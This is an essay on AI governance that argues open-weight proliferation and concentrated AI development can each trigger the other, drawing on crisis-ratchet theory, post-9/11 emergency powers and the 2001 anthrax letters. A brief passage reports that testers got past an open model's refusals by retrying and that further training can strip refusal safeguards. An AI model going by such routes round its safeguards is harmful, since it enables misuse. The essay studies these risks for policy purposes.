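# How AI proliferation disasters and AI centralization can each trigger the other

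## The two dangers and the claim that each can cause the other

Two dangers dominate the debate over who should hold powerful artificial intelligence (AI). *Proliferation* is the spread of dangerous AI capabilities to many actors, by release, theft, leak or copying. *Centralization* is the concentration of advanced AI development, or of authority over it, in one or a few actors. People who worry mostly about proliferation want tighter control over the technology, and people who worry mostly about centralization want more people to have it, so reducing one danger seems to increase the other. A less familiar claim is that each danger can also cause the other. If someone caused a catastrophe with a freely available model, a government might take control of AI in response and then keep it. If one project pulled far ahead of everyone else, it would become the most valuable target for theft, so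 its capabilities might spread anyway.

### Model weights, and why nobody can recall them

The systems behind ChatGPT and its competitors are neural networks, which pass information through layers of simple processing units. Each connection between two units has a strength, stored as a number. During training, a learning algorithm adjusts these numbers when the model makes mistakes, and the final numbers are the model's *weights*. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. But the weights are a file, so copying them costs almost nothing. Anyone with the file and enough computer chips can run the model or change it with further training.

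A *closed model* is one whose weights the developer keeps; outsiders reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface, if at all. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download. The Claude models of the American company Anthropic are closed. Meta's Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight. (People often call such models "open source", which is a little loose. Most developers that publish weights withhold the training code and data, so an outsider can run and modify the model but cannot retrace how the developer made it.)

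The distinction matters for safety because every request to a closed model passes through a system the developer controls. The developer can screen requests for signs of an attack, close abusers' accounts, repair the safeguards as weaknesses appear, and withdraw the model. The developer can do none of this when someone runs an open-weight model on their own machine. The only remaining protection is what the developer trained into the model, mainly a tendency to refuse harmful requests, and further training can remove it. Sometimes an attacker does not even need to retrain the model. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking exercise, and the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

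A developer that regrets releasing a model's weights can do little about it. Hugging Face and GitHub, two large websites for sharing models and code, can take the file down, which stops many casual users. But anyone, in any country, who has already downloaded it keeps a working copy and can pass it on. The developer can publish a safer version but cannot make people install it. Even Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter in favour of open models signed by the AI chipmaker and many other companies, concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control".

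An open release is not necessarily dangerous. A model without dangerous capabilities can do little damage in anyone's hands, and developers have some ways to keep such capabilities out. According to one result in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering harmful material from the training data can be ten times as effective against later tampering as defences added after training, though the model may also lose some useful knowledge. OpenAI tested its open-weight gpt-oss models by retraining them for harmful purposes, and reported that they stayed below its threshold for high risk.

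The worry is mostly about future open models, since open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, was about as good at hacking as closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the average lag in general ability at about four months. These figures may not hold, because two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made an unusually large jump in hacking ability, and AISI does not predict whether open models will repeat it. But if recent lags continue, open models will match a closed developer's new capability in less than a year, even if nobody breaks in.

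### A picture of each danger

A *misuse disaster* is large-scale harm that people cause using AI, for example in a biological or cyber attack. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives a hypothetical example. A biotechnology startup builds a model that can design cures and gives approved researchers access to it. Within weeks, the full model leaks onto the internet. An extremist group that has tried for years to engineer a lethal virus, but lacked the expertise, uses the model to design one, learn how to mass-produce it, and get around the checks on buying materials. The virus has a long incubation period, so it infects millions of people before anyone detects it.

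The startup in the story never meant to publish its model. Proliferation is broader than open release, and a restricted model that leaks does the same harm as one its developer released openly.

Experts disagree about how close such an attack is. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological or chemical weapons. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and a way to avoid detection, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is hard to determine how much those obstacles still hold people back. There is less disagreement about cyberattacks, because criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use AI in their operations.

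*Lasting control* means security powers over AI that a government takes in an emergency, or that a leading project acquires, and that persist without effective checks. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak (2026), a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, gives the example of a government that orders its tax authority to go after political opponents. If the government needs thousands of human officials to carry out the order, it has to consider that they might leak it, report it or resign. It would not face this obstacle if AI agents did the work. Barak adds that courts and legislatures have adapted to AI more slowly than the executive, so they may be unable to keep up with an executive that moves at AI speed. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that such a regime could also survive its ruler's death, a point at which dictatorships have often fallen.

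The definition also covers cases without a dictator. A government office would have lasting control if it decided which models anyone may release and answered to no court or legislature.

### How the debate sets the dangers against each other

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a powerful open-weight model, and some US officials reportedly considered banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The signatories of the Nvidia letter objected that open models prevent the gains from AI from being "concentrated in a few hands", and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026), published later in *Journal of Democracy*, presents open models as activists' only means of fighting authoritarianism.

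Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, did not sign the letter. He replied that open-weight models may carry a higher risk of misuse because nobody can withdraw them, and that in biology especially they might help attackers more than defenders. He opposed a ban but asked for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say even scrutiny short of a ban could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models.

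The same disagreement comes up over proposals to merge Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work) into a single project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively argues against a merger because it would raise the risk of concentrated power.

Barak describes the field as an axis running from control to distribution, on which a measure against one bad outcome can make another more likely. He thinks neither extreme would end well. On this view, the policymaker's job is to choose a point on the axis and accept the danger on that side. If one danger can lead to the other, though, an open release carries some risk of lasting control as well as of disaster, and concentrating development carries some risk of the proliferation that its supporters wanted to prevent.

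### The two causal chains

**Path one: from open release to lasting control**

1. A dangerous capability becomes openly available, typically because a developer releases the weights of a model that has it.
2. Someone uses the model to cause a misuse disaster.
3. A government takes emergency powers over AI. It might ban open models, require its approval for new ones, monitor users, or take over the leading developers.
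4. The powers stay in place after the emergency has passed, and nobody can effectively check them.

**Path two: from a concentrated project to misuse**

1. A government or a company gathers the most advanced AI development into one project, or a very few.
2. Outsiders now have stronger motives to get at what the project holds. They can steal the weights or persuade an insider to leak them. They can use *distillation*, which means training their own model on the outputs of the project's model so that it picks up some of the same abilities. Or they can attempt *replication*, which means independently building a model to match the closed one, usually in order to release it openly.
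3. One of these attempts succeeds, and the project loses exclusive control of the capability.
4. The capability spreads further, for example because the new holder publishes its weights.
5. Someone misuses it.

Each path can lead to the other. The misuse at the end of path two could be the disaster in path one, and a government that gains authority over all advanced AI at the end of path one may be running the kind of concentrated project that begins path two. But a path reaches its end only if every step in it happens, and some steps are supported by much more evidence than others.

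Several of the links have historical precedents, though none involves AI. Governments took on large new powers after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and again during the COVID-19 pandemic, and kept some of them. This fits the thesis of a *crisis ratchet*, in which government power grows during a crisis and afterwards shrinks only part of the way back. In the 1940s, Soviet spies smuggled bomb designs out of the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Emergency powers can therefore last and secret projects can leak, but it is harder to say how often either happens, or whether AI is similar enough to these cases for the comparison to hold.

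Other links have happened in part with AI. Path one starts with openly available models that have real hacking ability, and such models exist. In September 2026 Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, argued that one of them, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, poses a major risk of cyberattacks, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Criminals also use AI, but on a scale well short of disaster. There is no known mass-casualty attack carried out with AI's help.

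Kimi K3 itself is a partial example of path two. The White House accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's closed model Fable 5 to build it, according to Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI* (2026). If the accusation is right, a rival copied abilities from a leading closed developer and then offered the result to everyone. Even then, the example fits the chain imperfectly. Anthropic is one of several competing companies, so the episode is not evidence that concentration strengthens the motive to copy. Distillation also yields a weaker copy than theft would. Amodei thinks it can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it. As of December 2025, there were no known cases of model weight theft that were confirmed and publicly documented, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

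The rest is conjecture, including the central link in path one, a government's response to an AI-enabled disaster. CFG, a European think tank, warns that one misuse could end openness. Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes often about AI risk, is more definite. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), he expects the government to "go into panic mode and ban everything" as soon as an AI-assisted anthrax mailing kills two people. He reasons that the public hates paying to prepare for a threat and overreacts once it arrives. He also expects the early attacks to be small, since the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist attacks killed nobody. If he is right, the disaster in path one would not have to be very large to set off the emergency powers.

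He himself raises the best counterargument, that bioterrorism is so rare and AI improves so fast that a huge attack may become possible before any small one happens. The events of summer 2026 do not settle the matter, because when Washington debated and declined a ban on open-weight models, as Mozilla records, no disaster had prompted it to act.

The concentrated project in path two is hypothetical, since several companies still compete at the frontier. It is also unclear whether merging them would make theft more likely on balance. A single project would be a more valuable target than any one company is now, but it might also be better protected, especially if a government ran it, because governments have classified intelligence about attackers that private developers lack.

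## How emergencies leave governments with more power

Path one ends with emergency powers over AI that outlast the emergency. No AI disaster has tested that step yet, but governments have taken new powers in response to many wars, depressions and terrorist attacks, and scholars have argued for decades about how much of that power governments later gave back. The best-known answer is the crisis ratchet, which the American economist Robert Higgs set out in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987).

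### Higgs's five stages

Higgs wanted to explain why the US federal government grew so much in the twentieth century. By conventional measures it was three to six times as large in the 1980s as in 1900, according to a summary of the book by the Independent Institute, an American think tank. Many economists treated this growth as a by-product of industrialization. Higgs argued that the government's authority over the economy grew mostly in a few bursts, during the two world wars and the Great Depression. He divides each burst into five stages:

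1. **Normal times.** Government grows slowly.
2. **Expansion.** A crisis begins, and government suddenly becomes much larger.
3. **Maturity.** It stays near its peak while the crisis lasts.
4. **Partial retreat.** The crisis ends, and government gives up much of what it took, but not all.
5. **A new normal.** Slow growth resumes from a level above the old trend.

The last stage is easy to misread because government would have grown a little without the crisis. Suppose its size is 100 before a crisis and normally grows 2% a year, so that it would have reached about 122 ten years later. If the crisis pushes it up to 200 and it has fallen back to 115 by then, it is larger than before, but there has been no ratchet. If it has fallen back only to 140, there may have been one, but only if the gap lasts. If growth is slower afterwards and government returns to its old trend, the crisis made only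 a temporary difference. Higgs calls the assumption that the gap lasts critical. It is also hard to check, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the crisis.

Higgs is concerned more with what a government has the authority to do than with how much it spends. A government that needs a larger army can raise taxes and offer enough pay to attract volunteers, which is expensive but involves no new kind of power. If it drafts people instead, it may spend less, but it gains the authority to make them serve. Higgs thinks governments in a crisis are drawn to the second method because it hides the cost. Taxpayers see their tax bills, but few work out what a conscript would have earned elsewhere.

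A law that required permission to publish model weights would add very little to public spending, because developers and users would bear most of the cost. A ratchet in AI policy could therefore be almost undetectable from budget figures.

### The evidence from public spending

An earlier theory, about spending, comes from *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom* (Peacock and Wiseman, 1961). Peacock and Wiseman found that British government spending rose from 9% of national product in 1890 to 37% in 1955, with most of the rise around the two world wars. They called this the *displacement effect*. They argued that voters' ideas about tolerable taxes hold spending down in quiet times, but a war makes people accept higher taxes, and they go on accepting them afterwards. The government can then afford things it already wanted. Wars also reveal problems that people had overlooked,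 such as poor health services, which they called the "inspection effect". Responsibility also tends to move from local to central government.

An obvious objection is that wars leave bills behind. In the chapter *War-Related and Defense Expenditures*, Peacock and Wiseman removed debt interest, war pensions, war damage compensation and defence from the totals, and concluded that the displacement was still there. Their figures, in pounds per head at 1900 prices, include these:

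| Year | All government spending | Without war-related and defence spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| 1920 | 12.9 | 5.1 |
| 1938 | 17.9 | 9.7 |
| 1950 | 23.8 | 15.5 |

The first column more than doubles across the First World War, but civilian spending, in the second column, rises much less. It grew by about 2.7% a year from 1910 to 1920, no faster than the 3.6% a year between the wars. From 1938 to 1950 it grew by 4% a year. The Second World War is better evidence, because civilian spending per head rose by 60% between 1938 and 1950 while national product per head barely rose.

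Data covering longer periods give the theory less support. *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-run Government Expenditure* (Durevall and Henrekson, 2010) examined Sweden from 1800 and Britain from 1830, both up to 2006. Spending as a share of the economy did stay higher after the First World War in both countries, even though Sweden was neutral, so a country does not have to fight in a war to have a crisis. After the Second World War, steady growth in Swedish spending hides any lasting jump, and in Britain a jump appears only if one ignores the underlying trend. Swedish spending also peaked during economic crises in 1982 and 1993, but it fell after each one.

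Durevall and Henrekson also tested a version of the ratchet in which recessions raise the spending share more than booms lower it. The clearest asymmetry was in Britain after 1948, but it came from rapid growth in good times, the opposite of what a crisis theory would predict. They conclude that the ratchet is not a general cause of growth in government spending.

This is a serious problem for the displacement effect. It is less serious for Higgs, whose main claim is about authority, but it leaves him without the kind of evidence that would be easiest to check.

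### What could keep a power in place

The most familiar explanation is bureaucratic. An emergency agency's staff want to keep their jobs, and it soon has clients who want to keep its services. The agency also employs most of the experts who can judge whether it is still necessary. Higgs sees some merit in this explanation but thinks it explains too little, because government also grew through new court interpretations of the Constitution and new laws that directly restrict what people and businesses may do.

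An emergency law can stay in force after the emergency ends, which lets a later government use powers that have been sitting unused. In 1917 Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act, a wartime measure that gave the president authority over gold and foreign exchange. In 1933 Franklin Roosevelt used it to close the country's banks, the first of several steps that took the United States off the gold standard.

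Court decisions made in an emergency also outlast it. In 1917 the Supreme Court upheld, by five votes to four, a law that raised railway workers' pay to prevent a national strike. In 1934 the Court drew on that case to uphold Minnesota's emergency relief for people who could not pay their mortgages. The Court reasoned that an emergency does not create power but "may furnish the occasion for the exercise of power". Lawyers could then cite that principle in disputes unrelated to railways.

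People who benefit from emergency measures lobby to keep what they gained. During the First World War, a federal board that settled labour disputes supported workers' right to form unions and bargain collectively. Congress wrote much the same rights into a recovery law in 1933. When the Supreme Court struck that law down in 1935, Senator Robert Wagner hurried another through Congress with almost identical provisions.

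Higgs puts the most weight on changed expectations. People who live under emergency controls find that elections still take place and newspapers still appear, so opponents' warnings look exaggerated. Officials get better at running the controls, and nobody learns to manage without them. By the next crisis, measures that once seemed extreme have a precedent. This explanation is plausible but hard to test. Higgs himself says that ideological change tends to show up as whatever the other causes don't explain, and a remainder like that can be made to fit almost any history.

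Fear of blame may matter most for security powers. An official who lifts a restriction shortly before an attack will have to answer for it, but one who keeps a useless restriction can cite the absence of attacks as proof that it works. There is little direct evidence for this. *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7* (Vermeule, 2008) describes the standard worry that fear and the urge to rally round the flag make legislators hand over massive powers. That would explain why legislators grant the powers, but not why they leave them in place years later, when the fear has faded.

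### Emergencies and democratic decline

Cross-country studies of emergency declarations address Higgs's real subject more directly than spending data do. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This is a relative increase, so if the usual risk were 2% a year (an invented figure), the risk during an emergency would be 3.5%.

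The estimate is not very precise. An earlier edition, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), covered the same number of democracies over the same years but put the increase at 59%. The two researchers' Good Authority article, *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), describes that version, which used ratings by more than 3,000 country experts to identify 54 cases of substantial erosion or breakdown and adjusted for factors such as economic development and inequality. When a serious decline coincided with an emergency, democracy went on to collapse in 86% of cases.

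Lührmann and Rooney's main example is Turkey. After a failed coup in 2016, President Recep Tayyip Erdogan declared an emergency that let him issue decrees with the force of law. His government jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed 1,500 civil groups. Lührmann and Rooney add that such powers also last because an opposition that wins office inherits them and may find them useful.

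The emergencies may not have caused the decline. A leader who already wants to weaken the courts and the press has a strong reason to declare an emergency, and might have done much of the damage without one. Emergencies and decline would then occur together even if the declarations had no effect. The title of the earlier edition reflects this worry by comparing emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of illness.

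Turmoil could also cause both emergency declarations and democratic decline. The economists Bjørnskov and Voigt find that major government crises, riots and revolutions are the domestic events most likely to trigger a state of emergency. In *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (2018), they report that governments are more likely to declare emergencies over political turmoil during an economic crisis. Riots and economic crises can damage a democracy without any declaration, so they may account for some of the decline that follows one, even after adjusting for development and inequality.

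Natural disasters offer a fairer test because governments cannot cause them at will. *Emergencies* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2022) concludes that governments probably use disasters as a pretext to increase their power, and finds that basic human rights suffer more where an emergency is easier to declare. Governments still choose whether to declare an emergency after a disaster, so some selection bias remains.

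*Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were substantially more likely in democracies, and that better rule of law raised the risk. Selection cannot easily explain this result either, since misuse is evidently not confined to aspiring dictators.

Counting declarations can also miss powers that governments acquire in other ways. Congress passed the Patriot Act, for example, as an ordinary statute. In India, according to the Israel Democracy Institute, the president has issued so many orders on the government's initiative that they amount to undeclared rule by decree. Even a perfect study of this kind would measure the general health of a democracy, while Higgs makes the narrower claim that particular powers remain after the crisis that justified them. A democracy can keep such powers without eroding enough to appear in the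 data.

### Posner and Vermeule's objection

*Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), by the American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, disputes a constitutional version of the ratchet thesis, on which each emergency leaves the executive stronger and individual rights weaker. A ratchet needs a part that stops it turning back, and Posner and Vermeule see nothing in politics that does this. The thesis also requires people to accept emergency changes without foreseeing that they will be stuck with them, which Posner and Vermeule find implausible. They think long-term changes in technology and population explain the growth of executive power better than emergencies do. Individual rights have also expanded, which would be odd if emergencies kept wearing them away.

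Governments have given back many emergency powers. The US government nationalized the railways during the First World War and returned them in 1920. The Supreme Court upheld emergency rent control in Washington in 1921 and turned against it three years later. These reversals fit Higgs's account, which includes a stage of partial retreat. The dispute is over whether the power that remains after the retreat is large, lasting and due to the crisis.

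Governments may keep emergency powers partly because laws are hard to repeal. A permanent statute stays in force until repealed, and in the United States repeal needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress. In 2019 Congress voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and Trump vetoed the resolution. So a president can take a power with little support in Congress and keep it even when a majority votes to end it. This does not apply to powers with an end date, which lapse unless renewed.

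Higgs's account of hidden costs also answers the point about rationality, since rational voters can accept a bad policy if they are poorly informed about its costs. On changed expectations, the legal scholar Mark Tushnet replied to Posner and Vermeule that emergencies expand what is politically possible. Posner and Vermeule agreed in *Emergencies and political change*, but stressed that this can be good. That concedes a good deal to Higgs, but it does not show that the changes go mostly in one direction.

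The argument from long-term trends is harder to answer. Roosevelt closed the banks in 1933 under a law from 1917, and population growth does not explain why that law was still in force. But the banks were failing, and Congress might well have given him the same authority that week if he had lacked it.

Posner and Vermeule make a good case that governments do not always keep the powers they gain in emergencies. They do much less to show that a particular power will go away if it has no end date and an agency defends it.

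Vermeule accepts that executives usually gain authority in emergencies, and asks a separate question, whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them. After a real attack, it may well be right to give a government some new power. In the AI case, it may also be right for the government to keep some of it. A war ends, but if someone used an open-weight model to make a weapon, copies of the model would still be in circulation years later. Emergency powers that persist therefore amount to lasting control only if nobody can effectively check them.

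### When a power should be expected to last

Higgs's mechanisms imply that an emergency power is more likely to persist under these conditions:

- **No automatic end.** The law has no *sunset clause*, a provision that ends a power on a set date unless legislators renew it, or they renew it routinely.
- **A permanent home.** An agency with its own staff and budget administers the power.
- **Hidden costs and organized beneficiaries.** Most of the people who pay do not notice, or have little influence, while some group gains enough to lobby for the power.
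- **Approval in court.** Judges have upheld it on grounds that reach beyond the original emergency.
- **A threat with no clear end.** Officials cannot show that the danger has passed, so whoever gives up the power risks blame for the next attack.
- **Habit.** The public has lived with the power for years and has seen few of the harms that its opponents predicted.

Checking a case requires comparing the government's authority several years later, including powers it holds but does not use, with the authority it would probably have had without the crisis. A power that meets most of these conditions but disappears anyway is evidence against Higgs's account. So is a power that lasts while meeting almost none of them, because something else must be keeping it in place.

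## The response to 9/11 and the anthrax letters

Two attacks in the autumn of 2001 led the United States to adopt security powers that now have a 25-year record. On 11 September, hijackers from the terrorist group al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people. A week later, someone began posting letters containing anthrax spores, which killed five people. The hijackings led to much broader powers than the letters did, but the letters are the closer parallel to AI misuse because the attacker made a weapon from bacteria that scientists were growing for legitimate research.

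### What became of the post-9/11 powers

| Measure | Adopted | Original end date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National emergency | 14 September 2001 | One year, renewable by the president | In force after 25 renewals |
| Authorization for Use of Military Force | 18 September 2001 | None | In force |
| Patriot Act: 14 sections due to expire | 26 October 2001 | End of 2005 | Permanent since March 2006 |
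| Patriot Act: roving wiretaps and Section 215 | 26 October 2001 | End of 2005 | Lapsed in March 2020 |
| Bulk collection of phone records | Late 2001, in secret | None | Banned in June 2015 |
| Authorization for war in Iraq | October 2002 | None | Repealed in December 2025 |
| Department of Homeland Security | 25 November 2002 | None | Permanent |
| Section 702 surveillance | July 2008 | End of 2012 | Lapsed in June 2026, but still running under a court order |

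The yearly deadline on the post-9/11 national emergency does little to limit it, because the president holds the emergency powers and also decides whether to renew them. President George W. Bush declared the emergency three days after the hijackings, which gave him more authority to mobilize troops. Under a 1976 law, such an emergency expires after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. Every president since has done so, according to Zhang (2026), in *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*. The reason given in the Federal Register's *Notice of August 29, 2025* (2025) is that "the terrorist threat continues". Presidents have also kept renewing a second emergency, declared on 23 September 2001, which lets the government impose sanctions on groups it labels terrorist.

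The Authorization for Use of Military Force has no end date. In it, Congress authorized the president to use force against those who carried out or aided the 9/11 attacks, or who harboured them. The White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026) cites the authorization as the basis for detention at Guantanamo Bay in 2025, for operations against the jihadist group ISIS in Iraq and Syria, and for strikes on ISIS in Nigeria on 25 December. The United States is therefore using the law against a group that al-Qaeda publicly broke with in 2014.

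Congress repealed the separate authorization for the Iraq war more than 22 years after the invasion. The House of Representatives voted for repeal several times before the Senate first agreed in 2023, but that bill did not become law. The repeal passed in 2025 because both chambers put it into the annual defence bill, according to Roll Call's *Congress inches toward reclaiming war powers with AUMF repeals* (2025). It took little power from the president, since American forces continued to operate in Iraq under the 2001 authorization.

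The Patriot Act widened the government's powers to search, wiretap and demand records. Most of the act had no end date, but Congress set 16 sections to expire at the end of 2005. It then made 14 of them permanent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Improvement and Reauthorization Act of 2005* (2006). The other two covered roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone, and Section 215, which let the government demand "any tangible thing" relevant to an intelligence or terrorism investigation. Congress also put an end date on a "lone wolf" power from 2004, which allowed surveillance of a foreign terrorism suspect without evidence of a link to any group. Congress repeatedly extended all three powers, and it kept renewing the lone-wolf power even after the Justice Department acknowledged in 2009 that it had never used it (Liu, 2021, *Origins and Impact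 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*).

Section 215 also became the legal basis for a secret programme that collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, started the programme soon after the attacks. From 2006 it ran the programme under Section 215, with orders from a court that hears intelligence cases in secret. The records gave the numbers and times of calls but not what people said. The public found out only in 2013, when the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about it. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never authorized bulk collection, and Congress banned it. The government could still get phone records, but it had to start from a specific person, account or device.

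The three remaining powers expired on 15 March 2020, and Congress never renewed them because the House and the Senate passed different renewal bills that spring and didn't reconcile them. As the Justice Department told two senators, the law on roving wiretaps and business records went back to its wording of 25 October 2001, the day before the Patriot Act. The powers still apply to investigations that began before they expired. If they had been permanent, the same deadlock would have kept them in place. This is strong evidence that sunset clauses matter, though Congress took more than 18 years to let these powers expire.

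Even after a surveillance power lapses, the surveillance may continue and the power may be restored. Section 702, which let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target, grew out of another secret programme that Bush authorized in October 2001. Its sunset clause repealed it on 12 June 2026. But the intelligence court had reportedly approved another year of surveillance in March, and that approval remains valid, according to *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Two senior Republican senators also urged the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. By November, Democrats on the intelligence committees were trying to restore the power before the newly elected Congress took office, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before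 New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported that they hoped to use the defence bill, although the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the programme.

The Department of Homeland Security is the most visible permanent change. It opened in 2003, combining all or part of 22 agencies and about 170,000 employees. The government gained less new authority than the department's size suggests, since many of those agencies, such as the Coast Guard, had existed for decades. But counterterrorism now had a permanent department, and the mission has outlasted the original threat. *America built a fortress after 9/11* (Lachter, 2026) reports that the FBI now considers lone attackers who radicalize online a greater danger than complex al-Qaeda plots.

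Michael McConnell, a law professor and former federal judge, argues in City Journal's *The Emergency Presidency at Twenty-Five* that Bush's extraordinary powers have become ordinary. He also points out that Bush went to Congress for the most important ones. The record is therefore a mixed precedent for lasting control. Legislators, judges and journalists could all check these powers, and they did check the collection of phone records. But the programme's secrecy kept the public from objecting for twelve years.

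### Five deaths and a closed Senate building

The anthrax letters came in two batches, postmarked 18 September and 9 October 2001. The first went to news organizations and the second to two Democratic senators, Majority Leader Tom Daschle and Judiciary Committee Chairman Patrick Leahy. Twenty-two people developed anthrax. Eleven had the skin form of the disease, and all of them survived. The other eleven inhaled the spores, and five of them died: a newspaper photo editor in Florida, two postal workers in Washington, a hospital worker in New York and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut. The postal workers were exposed without opening a letter, because sorting machines squeezed the sealed envelopes and forced spores into the air.

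An aide opened the letter to Daschle on 15 October. The House suspended business for several days, and the Senate's Hart office building stayed closed for three months. The Environmental Protection Agency spent about $27 million cleaning up Capitol Hill. Congress passed the final version of the Patriot Act on 24 and 25 October, while many members were still shut out of their offices.

The dates mostly rule out the anthrax letters as the cause of the Patriot Act. The Senate had already passed its version by 96 votes to 1 on 11 October, and the House had passed a similar bill the next day. The letters may have discouraged members from reopening the text, but the bill already had a large majority.

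The anthrax letters had a clearer effect on biological weapons policy. They killed five people and led to permanent regulation and billions of dollars of spending, which gives some support to Scott Alexander's prediction that two deaths from an AI-assisted anthrax attack would lead to a ban. But the letters arrived while the country was still in shock from 9/11, and many people assumed the same enemy had sent them. Five deaths in a calmer year might have had much less effect.

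### The suspect in the government's own laboratory

The FBI took almost seven years to identify the person it now holds responsible. In 2002 the attorney general publicly called Steven Hatfill, a former Army researcher, a "person of interest". Hatfill had nothing to do with the letters, and in 2008 the government settled his lawsuit for $5.8 million.

By then, genetic evidence had pointed investigators elsewhere. The spores belonged to the Ames strain, which is rare in nature but common in vaccine research. Scientists grew bacteria from the letters, noticed that a few colonies looked unusual, and traced the differences to mutations. They developed tests for four of these mutations and ran them on more than 1,000 Ames samples from laboratories that held the strain. Eight samples contained all four. According to the FBI, all eight came from a single flask, RMR-1029, at the Army's infectious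 disease institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland.

Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had spent decades working on anthrax vaccines there, was in charge of the flask. More than 100 people had access to it, so investigators needed other evidence to single him out. They found that he had worked alone in his laboratory unusually late on the nights before the mailings. They also believed that he had submitted a misleading sample to avoid suspicion. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, as prosecutors were preparing to charge him. In its *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), the Justice Department concluded that he had acted alone and suggested that he had wanted to rescue his vaccine programme, which was in trouble before the attacks and flourished after them.

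No court tested this case, and the science is weaker than the Justice Department made it sound. At the FBI's request, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, examined the laboratory work. Its *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation of the 2001 Anthrax Letters* (2011) found that it was "not possible to reach a definitive conclusion" about the source of the spores from the scientific evidence alone. The genetic results supported a link to the flask, but the same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture, and the FBI had not done enough to rule that out. If the spores in the letters did come from the flask, they had gone through at least one more round of growth after leaving it. The committee did not judge whether Ivins was guilty, since that also depended on evidence from outside the laboratory.

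Ivins's guilt is less certain than the bacteria's origin in a laboratory. The committee accepted that the letters contained the Ames strain, which is so rare in nature that the attacker almost certainly used bacteria from a laboratory, whether or not they came from that flask. The case is relevant to AI even if Ivins was innocent, because a programme meant to protect people from anthrax probably gave someone the means to attack them with it. If the FBI is right, the attacker worked for the programme.

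### More rules, more money and more laboratories

Before 2001, American laboratories could keep many of the most dangerous pathogens without telling the government. A 1996 law covered only transfers between laboratories. Congress had passed it after a man with white-supremacist ties bought plague bacteria by mail order.

The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of June 2002 extended the rules to cover possession. Any laboratory that holds a *select agent* (a pathogen or toxin on an official list) must register with the government and meet security standards. The FBI must screen everyone who has access, and none of these requirements has an end date.

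Congress also spent heavily on defence against biological attack. *Billions for Biodefense* (Ari Schuler, 2005) estimated that federal spending on civilian biodefence rose from $414 million in 2001 to $7.6 billion in 2005. The 2005 figure is unusually high because it includes $2.5 billion for Project BioShield, a fund for buying vaccines and drugs that have no ordinary commercial market. BioShield received about $5.6 billion for its first ten years, from 2004. The results were uneven. In 2006 the government cancelled BioShield's first large contract, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine, after the manufacturer missed a deadline. After the first ten years, Congress authorized another $2.8 billion for the next five.

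Some of the biodefence money paid for laboratories. The number registered to work with select agents at biosafety level 3, the second-highest grade of containment, rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, reported these figures in *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009). It also found that no federal agency knew how many such laboratories existed in total, or how many the country needed. By the end of 2008, about 400 institutions and nearly 15,000 people had permission to handle select agents, according to *World at Risk* (2008), the report of a commission set up by Congress on weapons of mass destruction.

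The exact increase in these numbers since 2001 is unknown because possession did not require registration then. But better counting alone does not explain the rise after 2004, since the registration rules were already in force.

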